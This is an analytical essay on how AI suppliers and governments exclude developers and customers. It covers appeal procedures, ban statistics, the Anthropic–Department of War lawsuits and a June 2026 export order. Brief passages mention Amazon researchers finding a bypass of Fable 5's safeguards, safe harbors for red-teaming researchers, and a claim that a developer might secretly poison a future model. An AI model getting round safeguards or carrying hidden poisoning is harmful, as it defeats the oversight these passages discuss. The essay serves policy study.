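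Suppliers can answer that most of their contracts already let them drop a customer for much weaker reasons. Published grounds and visible decisions would restrain them more than they are restrained now. Customers are also protected when they have good alternatives. Microsoft restricted Fable 5 internally because Anthropic insisted on storing users' requests for up to 30 days, and could do so easily because it had other models. But good alternatives would protect a reckless developer just as well. Anything that makes exclusion harder to escape, such as a shared list or a rule binding every cloud company, also makes a wrongful exclusion more damaging.

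## Appeals to the supplier

A customer that believes a supplier excluded it by mistake normally has to appeal to that supplier first. Suppliers designed their published appeal procedures mostly for users they suspect of misuse or of connecting from an unsupported country. No supplier is known to have a separate procedure for a developer it excludes over poor safety practices. Such a developer would still need to find out what it is accused of and reach someone who can reverse the decision.

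### How three suppliers handle an appeal

Anthropic asks banned users to appeal by logging in to the banned account and filling out a form, which goes to its Safeguards team, the staff who enforce its rules. Anthropic sets no deadline and warns that replies are taking longer than usual. Users can export their data without contacting anyone, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic has paused a whole organization because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review from the same screen.

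OpenAI promises less about giving reasons. According to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company "may" notify users of the details and reasons for a decision, and "may reassess" it if they appeal. Users appeal through a link in the deactivation email or a web form. OpenAI asks them for account numbers and any relevant context, but context is hard to supply if they don't know what they are accused of. In its general instructions, OpenAI promises only a prompt reply, but *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026), also from OpenAI, gives a target of 10 business days for most appeals.

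Google Cloud has the clearest written procedure. According to its *Policy violations FAQ*, it emails a project's owner to explain why it has issued a warning and how to fix the problem, but in a security emergency it may suspend the project without warning. The owner can appeal through a form in the online console, and staff reply within two business days in most cases. In practice, replies can take longer. In December 2025, a customer wrote on Google Cloud's community forum that more than eight days had passed without an answer (Khaled_m, 2025, *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project*). The accepted reply contrasted the official two days with "the reality" of appeals over major violations.

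Google Cloud is stricter than Anthropic about data. A suspension shuts down the project's running workloads, and Google Cloud tells owners to appeal if they want their data back. According to its *Project suspension guidelines*, Google Cloud marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months. Full deletion follows about 30 days later, and some stored files are deleted much sooner. An AI developer that kept the only copy of its model weights there could lose them while appealing the suspension.

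### Anthropic's bans and reversals

Anthropic publishes totals for each half-year. The percentages below follow from its rounded figures:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
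| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, while reversals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the jump in reversals. Its automated checks may have caught more innocent users, its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or the company may have corrected a single large error.

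The periods are not strictly comparable. For late 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic described its bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy. In its January 2026 update, it also mentioned breaches of its terms of service and regional rules, so the later totals may include more kinds of ban. Some appeals also span two periods, because a user who appeals in late June may not hear back until July.

Anthropic doesn't separate individuals from companies in these totals, and most of the accounts probably belong to individuals. The bans were for many reasons, but careless AI development wasn't one of them. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often a supplier would misjudge an AI developer.

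The European Commission reports that online platforms in the EU have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. Those include decisions to remove posts as well as to close accounts, so Anthropic's lower reversal rate is not evidence that it makes fewer mistakes.

### Estimating the true error rate

The people who appeal Anthropic's bans aren't a random sample of those banned, so 10.6 percent can't be treated as the share of bans that were wrong. Someone who opened fifty accounts to copy Claude's answers will probably abandon a banned account and open another. An innocent user may also give up, especially if a rival chatbot can do the same job. Some guilty users appeal because they lose nothing by trying. Reviewers make mistakes too, so a rejected appeal doesn't prove that the ban was right.

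The published figures are consistent with a wide range of error rates. If all 42,000 reversals were correct and Anthropic made no other mistakes, about 0.4 percent of its bans were wrong. If users who never appealed were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the error rate would be 10.6 percent, or about 1.2 million accounts. The rate could be higher still, because reviewers may have rejected some valid appeals.

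A random audit would narrow the range. Anthropic could draw 2,000 bans from the whole half-year, regardless of whether the user appealed, and give them to reviewers who had no part in the original decisions. If the reviewers judged 40 of them to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2 percent, plus or minus about 0.6 percentage points, which would mean roughly 160,000 to 300,000 mistaken bans. Anthropic could also mix in accounts it had never banned, without telling the reviewers which were which, to test whether the reviewers tend to side with the company.

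Business accounts would need their own sample, because 2,000 random bans might include hardly any. The auditors should also contact some of the banned users, because an account's records may not show, for example, that someone who asked about poisons was writing a novel.

### Mistaken suspensions in 2026

On April 17, 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a Latin American payments company. Mint reported that Anthropic's email cited "a high volume of signals associated with your account which violate our Usage Policy" but named no rule. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, complained on X that Belo could appeal only by filling out a Google Form. Staff lost their conversation histories and the tools they had connected to Claude. Belo also had access to Google's Gemini but couldn't transfer those histories and connections there.

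Anthropic restored the accounts about 15 hours later. It apologized to Belo and said it had investigated the appeal. Molina said the suspension was apparently a false positive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic acted because of the appeal or the bad publicity. Other users claimed they had been submitting the same form for months without success.

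The vague notice would have been a problem even if Anthropic had been right. If one employee had misused Claude, Belo would have needed to know which account and which rule were involved before it could close that account and keep the others.

That June, an OpenAI error suspended many unrelated users at once. "An issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended," OpenAI wrote on its status page, without giving the number of users or the cause. The incident took place on June 5 and lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). OpenAI said it had restored the accounts and emailed their owners.

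Some users said they were still locked out. In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's forum, rvarella asked why the company was rejecting appeals without explanation after the fault. The reply confirmed the fault and told anyone still affected to open a support ticket. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a reply suggested that OpenAI might have processed one user's appeal before the wider fix. *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident* describes the loss of an account on June 25 and a standard rejection on June 30 that ruled out further requests. OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed any mistaken suspensions on June 25.

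Nobody has verified these users' reports, but the problem they describe is plausible. A reviewer who considers one account at a time may uphold a ban because of a violation flag, without knowing that faulty software produced it. A supplier that discovers such a fault should reopen every appeal it rejected while the fault was present, including those from users who have stopped asking.

A business can also suffer serious harm from a mistake that its supplier corrects almost at once. On May 19, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the production account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. Google restored access seven minutes after Railway filed an emergency ticket, according to webhosting.today (2026), but Railway was offline for about eight hours. Its systems at AWS and in its own data centers kept running, but customers couldn't reach them. According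 to Railway's own account, *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), part of its network depended on Google Cloud, so the outage spread as stored routing information expired. An appeal could not have been much faster, so Railway needed somebody at Google to check the decision before the software carried it out.

### Researchers who test models

Outside researchers have a particular reason to fear bans, because testing a model's safeguards looks a lot like attacking them. To find out whether a model will help with a scam, a researcher has to ask it for help with one. In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited such research. Researchers who lost their accounts often had no formal way to appeal. The risk of losing an account could by itself deter researchers,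 since many needed the same account for other work.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who tested its models in good faith. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not close or restrict their accounts for such testing. Researchers would qualify only if they obeyed the law and followed the company's rules for reporting flaws. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

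One objection is that attackers would call themselves researchers. Under the proposal, protection would depend on what someone did, which the company could examine afterwards. That works well for lawsuits, which come later, but less well for account access, because an attacker could do damage before anyone checked. Companies could approve researchers in advance, but this would favor people at well-known institutions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent outsiders help decide who qualifies, either beforehand or when a researcher disputes a suspension.

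OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere already allowed stress tests of its models but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI's later Trusted Access for Cyber program does not promise to keep researchers' accounts open. During its 2025 dispute with OpenAI, Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for safety evaluations. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's general appeal instructions offer researchers a separate route.

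Protecting researchers also makes it easier to identify unsafe developers, because a developer that can ban its testers will face fewer findings like those about FoloToy's bear.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

In the United States, a customer's right to appeal depends mostly on its contract, because constitutional due process restrains governments, not private suppliers. The EU's Digital Services Act gives some customers rights even if the supplier didn't choose to offer them. It imposes more duties on some kinds of service than on others.

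If a hosting service, which stores information for its users, suspends an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must explain the decision by the time the suspension begins. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU (2022), requires the explanation to cover the facts, the contract term, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. An email like the one Belo received would probably not meet these requirements if the law covered the customer.

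Online platforms, such as social networks, have further duties because they also spread users' information to the public. They must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and they can't let software decide those complaints without supervision by qualified staff. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body of their choice, certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a highly complex case. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The body's decision isn't binding, so a platform could lose and still keep the ban. The user can go to court at any stage. Small companies are largely exempt from the platform duties.

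The Act also requires all but small companies to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to the random audit described above, although a company could meet it with much weaker evidence.

EU lawmakers wrote the Digital Services Act before chatbots became popular, and it applies unevenly to AI services. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, the catalog of customized GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. OpenAI lets users challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the complaints process. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the Act. Neither company includes its API, which businesses such as FoloToy use to build products.

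On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, above the 45 million threshold for designation. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the service's risks to society, undergo independent audits and share data with vetted researchers, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). These duties could help researchers study ChatGPT, but they don't give anyone a new right to appeal a ban. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", as Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) explains, and it is still unclear how far the duties extend to chats that don't search the web.

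A cloud company stores its customers' data, so it is probably a hosting service and has to give reasons for some suspensions. It usually isn't an online platform, because it doesn't spread that data to the public, and its customers therefore have no right under the Act to a complaints process or a dispute body.

Even the duty to give reasons may not help an unsafe developer. It applies when a supplier objects to "information provided by the recipient", but failing to test a model is conduct rather than information. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, argues that the Act's definition of moderation should cover behavior as well as content. A court that agreed might still hesitate to extend that definition to behavior outside the service, such as hiding an incident from a regulator.

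### An appeal procedure for business customers

A business customer can ask for stronger protection in its contract. Suppose the cloud company serving Tarn, the fictional developer, has barred it from large training runs until an auditor reports. One Monday, automated monitoring flags a cluster that appears to be training anyway. The contract could set out these steps:

| Step | Time limit | What happens |
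|---|---|---|
| Warning | 24 hours to reply | An employee checks the flag and phones Tarn's named contact |
| Emergency suspension | Ends after 4 hours unless an employee confirms it | The supplier stops only the suspect cluster, without waiting for a reply |
| Written reasons | When any suspension begins | Tarn learns the rule, the dates, the cluster and how to fix the problem |
| Quick appeal | 2 business days | Someone new to the case looks for plain mistakes, such as a misread workload |
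| Full appeal | 10 business days | A senior reviewer considers evidence from both sides |
| Outside review | 30 days | An independent expert, whom both sides accepted in the contract, makes a binding decision |
| Data | Until 90 days after the final decision | Tarn can download its files |

Most of these limits are close to what suppliers already do. AWS may block a customer's resources if the customer doesn't answer an abuse notice within 24 hours. Google Cloud's usual target is two business days, and OpenAI's target in the UK is 10. The outside review has to be faster than the 90 days in the Digital Services Act, because the customer with 40,000 chips in the earlier example could finish a frontier training run in that time. The expert matters most if the supplier also sells a model that competes with Tarn's, because the supplier's staff would then be judging a rival.

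Tarn's finished models should keep running during the appeal, but the suspect cluster should stay off. If filing an appeal switched it back on, a developer that was breaking the rule could finish its training run before losing the appeal.

Suppose Tarn replies that the cluster was running safety tests for the auditor, and the cluster's job records confirm this by Wednesday. The supplier then restores the cluster and refunds the lost time. It should also correct anything it told other suppliers and check whether the same monitoring rule has wrongly flagged anyone else. If Tarn instead admits the violation but has since stopped, it has no grounds for appeal and should ask for re-admission.

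This procedure would cost far too much for 11.4 million accounts, most of them individual, but a supplier could afford it for the few customers that rent tens of thousands of chips. It could offer a shorter version to companies like Belo, which would have benefited more from a phone call before the suspension than from a panel of experts afterwards.

### Reasons and detection methods

Suppliers have a good reason to keep some notices vague. If Anthropic told a distiller that it had noticed fifty accounts paid for with the same card, the distiller would use different cards for the next fifty.

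A supplier can usually state the accusation without revealing how it detected the problem. In Tarn's case, it can identify the rule, the cluster and the dates, and leave out the traffic patterns that triggered the flag. That is enough for Tarn to find the right job records. AWS sometimes discloses more. Its abuse notices include the complaint it received and may contain extracts from the complainant's logs. AWS can share this evidence because it came from an outsider and not from its own detection system.

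Occasionally the accusation would reveal its source, for example if only one Tarn employee could have known about the training run. The outside expert could then see all the evidence in confidence and give Tarn a summary. This would put Tarn at a disadvantage, because the summary might leave out a detail that Tarn could have disproved. The supplier should have to convince the expert in each case that secrecy is necessary.

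How much detail the supplier should give about its reasons also depends on the customer. A verified company with a long contract can't easily come back under another name, and it has much more to lose from a mistaken exclusion than someone who just opened a free account. The Digital Services Act allows for such differences. It requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and requires none for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk.

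Secrecy is hardest to justify when a supplier excludes a developer for poor safety practice. The evidence would normally be an overdue filing, an auditor's finding or records of a concealed incident, and showing these to the developer wouldn't teach it how to evade detection.

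## Challenging an exclusion in court

A developer whose appeal fails can sue, and its chances of winning depend largely on who excluded it. A cloud company is bound mainly by its contract, but a government must normally give the developer notice, reasons and a chance to reply. If officials skipped these steps, a judge can overturn the exclusion.

### Suing a private supplier

Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer, pays its cloud company $10 million a month. The company closes Tarn's account overnight, saying Tarn broke the safety clause in their contract. Tarn's main claim would be breach of contract. It could argue that it followed the clause, or that the company didn't give it the 60 days the clause allowed to fix a breach. American courts also treat contracts as including a duty of good faith, but they rarely let that duty override an express right to end the contract for any reason. Such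 a right can also reduce the damages. If the company could lawfully have ended the contract on 30 days' notice, a court may compensate Tarn only for losing those 30 days.

Liability caps reduce the damages further. Cloud contracts commonly exclude compensation for lost profits and cap other damages at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, which for Tarn is $120 million. If the shutdown delays a new model and costs Tarn $300 million in profits, Tarn may recover none of it. Even if a judge struck out the exclusion of lost profits, the cap would leave Tarn $180 million short. A start-up that pays $500 a month for model access could recover at most $6,000, which would cover little of its legal fees.

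Some claims aren't subject to the cap. The California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract can't limit damages for willful injury, although it can still limit them for a pure breach of contract. Tarn would therefore need to prove a separate wrong, such as fraud. If the cloud company falsely told other suppliers that Tarn had hidden an incident, Tarn could sue for defamation. Calling Tarn "not careful enough" would probably count as opinion, which is much harder to sue over. A claim under competition law would also be separate from the contract.

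Tarn would probably rather have its chips back now than money in three years. It could ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial, but it would have to show that it was likely to win and that money couldn't repair the harm. Judges are reluctant to make two companies keep working together, especially if the customer can rent elsewhere. The contract may also require private arbitration, in which case other developers may never learn how the arbitrator interpreted the safety clause.

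A private exclusion can still raise a constitutional question if officials pushed for it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials can't punish a party's speech by coercing private companies into cutting ties with that party. A developer excluded this way would sue the officials.

### What a government owes

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far better procedures would reduce it, and the government's reasons for acting as it did. Damage to a company's reputation triggers due process protection only if the company also loses a legal right, such as the right to be considered for government contracts.

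In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied these principles to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Defense Department had listed as a Chinese military company. The government must warn a company, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply before acting, unless it shows a specific need for urgency. The judges left Hesai on the list while the department corrected its procedure, so a company that wins on procedure can stay excluded, at least for a while.

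### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is the fullest test so far of how courts treat a government's exclusion of an AI company. Anthropic was the seller, so it mainly stood to lose customers, not compute. The department excluded the company over a disagreement about contract terms, which it presented as a threat to national security.

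The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the history of the dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that surveillance law predated what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department.

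On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the military and rent compute to Anthropic, so Anthropic could have lost access to chips as well as customers.

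The formal designations of March 3 were narrower. One used 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The other used 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in department work.

Some contractors quickly certified that they didn't use Claude and rebuilt their tools around other models, according to Mondaq. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and a partner with a contract worth millions switched models for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It was seeking a court order when it gave that figure, which can't be checked against actual losses because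 Lin's injunction soon limited the damage.

### Two lawsuits, two results

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the 2018 law lets an excluded company take its challenge straight to the D.C. Circuit. On March 26, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the February orders and the § 3252 designation. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

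The final rulings also went opposite ways:

| Question | California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Does it require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Were milder measures available? | The department never properly considered them | The department could reasonably reject them |
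| Did Anthropic get due process? | No, it needed notice first | Yes, a later review was enough |
| Did officials retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

#### The California ruling

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this to mean covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its conditions openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier. She found no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

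For its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a public matter, that the punishment would deter an ordinary speaker, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech, which its own documents made difficult. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page risk memo and listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

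The memo also contained a basic technical mistake. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented uncontested evidence that it can't reach a model once the department has installed it. The installed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can update it only by delivering a whole new model, which the department tests before use. Michael repeated the warning in a court declaration on March 17 but dropped it a week later. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the department decides when to install new versions, so it had time to hear from Anthropic first.

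Lin also found two procedural faults. The law requires the department to explain to Congress which milder measures it considered, and Hegseth didn't discuss any in his letters. Department rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, not to the official negotiating the contract.

The government won on one claim, because Lin didn't accept that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means.

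#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He had no reason to doubt that its intentions were noble. Michael's mistake doesn't affect this reasoning, because the training happens before delivery.

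Katsas accepted that the department could stop using Claude entirely without reviewing each use. National Law Review reports that he doubted the harm to Anthropic's reputation, because investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion by then. Lin had given little weight to similar evidence of growth, since her injunction was already protecting the company.

The majority found no retaliation because the department had kept working with Anthropic through years of the company's safety advocacy and acted only when it refused the department's terms. The majority also found that the need to act quickly justified reviewing the exclusion afterward rather than beforehand. On April 17, Anthropic asked the department to withdraw the designation, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal* (2026). The department reaffirmed it on June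 3, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the list of verbs. She warned that the government could use the majority's reading to designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions officials dislike. National Law Review adds that the reading might cover a software company merely because it can cut off a customer that doesn't pay.

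I find Henderson's reading of the list more natural, but

 the majority's has some support in the text, because Congress wrote "any person" in § 4713 where § 3252 has "an adversary".

### How both rulings can stand

The two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252. Her ruling removed the designation under that statute and blocked both February orders, so civilian agencies may use Claude and military contractors may use it in their other business. The § 4713 exclusion still keeps it out of department work. National Law Review points out that the boundary is unclear in cases such as a contractor's personnel software containing Claude, and that some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

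The different wording doesn't explain the constitutional disagreement. Both courts considered much the same events but disagreed about whether officials had punished speech and whether Anthropic deserved a hearing first. Katsas saw the continued negotiations as evidence against retaliation, while Lin saw them as evidence that the department didn't truly fear sabotage. Neither court has to follow the other, because appeals from California go to a different circuit.

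On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic argues the decision conflicts with the circuit's own due process precedents. *Hesai*, decided five weeks before the Anthropic ruling, is probably one of them. The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. National Law Review reported in October that nothing further had happened in the California case since Lin made her injunction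 permanent.

### Excluding an unsafe developer lawfully

A government that wanted to exclude Tarn for poor safety practice would first need a statute that covers such conduct. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, an agency might argue under § 4713 that Tarn's weak security lets "any person" manipulate its model. But that section controls only what the government buys and what contractors use in government work. It wouldn't stop a cloud company from renting chips to Tarn for a commercial product. Hegseth's ban went further, and the government conceded that no statute authorized it. Congress would have to define the unsafe conduct and say what suppliers must do about it.

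The agency should also collect its evidence before it announces a decision. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, but Michael's memo is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth did not sign until the Tuesday. Lin took this to suggest that officials had written the reasons to fit the result. For Tarn, the file should already contain the auditor's report and the incident logs, and someone who has taken no part in any negotiation with Tarn should assess them.

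Tarn should then see the technical findings in draft. If the agency believes that Tarn's test models can still reach the internet, when Tarn disconnected them a month ago, ten days for a written reply would catch the mistake with little burden. Lin held that a similar exchange could easily have cleared up the department's misunderstanding. According to Anthropic's rehearing petition, the D.C. Circuit majority thought that hearing from Anthropic first wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision. That test is risky because it makes a missing hearing easier to excuse when the official is more determined.

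Urgency is the main exception. If a model is attacking hospitals, an agency shouldn't have to wait ten days for a letter before acting. But the department claimed an urgent need to exclude Anthropic while allowing up to six months to remove Claude. That can be reasonable, because replacing software in military systems takes time and an immediate ban stops new systems from depending on it. It still doesn't explain why the department couldn't have heard Anthropic's response in the first week. An emergency order against Tarn should expire unless the agency holds a prompt hearing, much as provisional orders would lapse after 45 days under the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

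Even an expedited lawsuit can take too long to help an excluded developer. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case on an expedited schedule, and the exclusion stayed in force throughout. Anthropic could keep selling to other customers, but a developer that had lost all its compute might not survive that long.

### Exclusion for having safety limits

Both courts trace the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to remove two limits that it considered necessary for safety. The government's supporters consider such limits dangerous. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. Katsas likewise worried that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court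 upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The military needs to know what a model will refuse to do before relying on it. It can test the model and buy another one if the refusals are unacceptable. Anthropic didn't dispute that. Labeling the company a security risk goes much further, because it also binds contractors and discourages other developers from setting similar limits.

Leading developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building biological weapons. If training a refusal counts as manipulation, officials could use § 4713 against a developer for taking precautions that a safety regulator might require. A law that allows exclusion for poor safety practice should therefore state that a restriction the developer has openly disclosed is not, by itself, evidence of risk.

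## Re-admitting an excluded customer or model

A developer that loses its appeal and its lawsuit can still regain access by fixing the fault. An appeal concerns the evidence that existed when the supplier or government made its decision, while re-admission depends on what has changed since. If Tarn, the fictional developer, hid its test model's break-in at another company, its appeal should fail. If it were reporting every incident on time a year later, it would have a good case for re-admission.

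The chance of returning also gives Tarn a reason to make repairs. Suppose access is worth $70 million more to Tarn than its best substitute, and the repairs cost $20 million. If they raise Tarn's chance of re-admission from zero to 50 percent, they are worth $35 million on average, so Tarn should make them. In general, repairs costing R are worthwhile when

R < (a − b) × (V − S),

where a is the chance of re-admission with the repairs and b is the chance without them. As before, V is the value of access and S the value of the best substitute. Under a permanent ban, a and b are both zero, and Tarn would do better to spend the $20 million on its own chips. A ban that simply expires has the same flaw, because Tarn gets back in whether or not it has repaired anything. But re-admission can also be too easy. A developer that expects to return within a week loses little by hiding an incident.

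### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The fullest AI example involves two models that a government blocked and then released. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners.

Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). On June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government referred only to a "trusted partner", which CNN identified as Amazon (Gold,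 in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico story, a senior White House official says the administration begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate before imposing export controls. But a person close to the company says officials never asked for cooperation and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, without describing the threat.

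At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, posted the log of a script that kept sending requests to Fable 5. The requests stopped working at 9:59 p.m.

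#### The dispute over the order's basis

Lutnick justified the order on national security grounds, writing that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by Dawn, 2026). Officials speaking anonymously complained more about Anthropic's conduct. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The official came close to calling Anthropic an unsafe developer, but the company's conduct wasn't the legal ground for the order.

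Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

The White House responded that it had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export-control agency BIS, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". The government hasn't published that evaluation. The published evidence therefore supports Anthropic's view of how serious this bypass was, although most of it comes from the company and doesn't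 rule out worse bypasses.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had never before treated remote access to a model as an export. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order but dropped the case once access returned, so no court decided the question.

#### Partial release and withdrawal

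Lutnick's letter included instructions for applying for a license (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026), but nobody published what would satisfy the department. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick which criteria he would use to lift the order, how long that would take and who would decide (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

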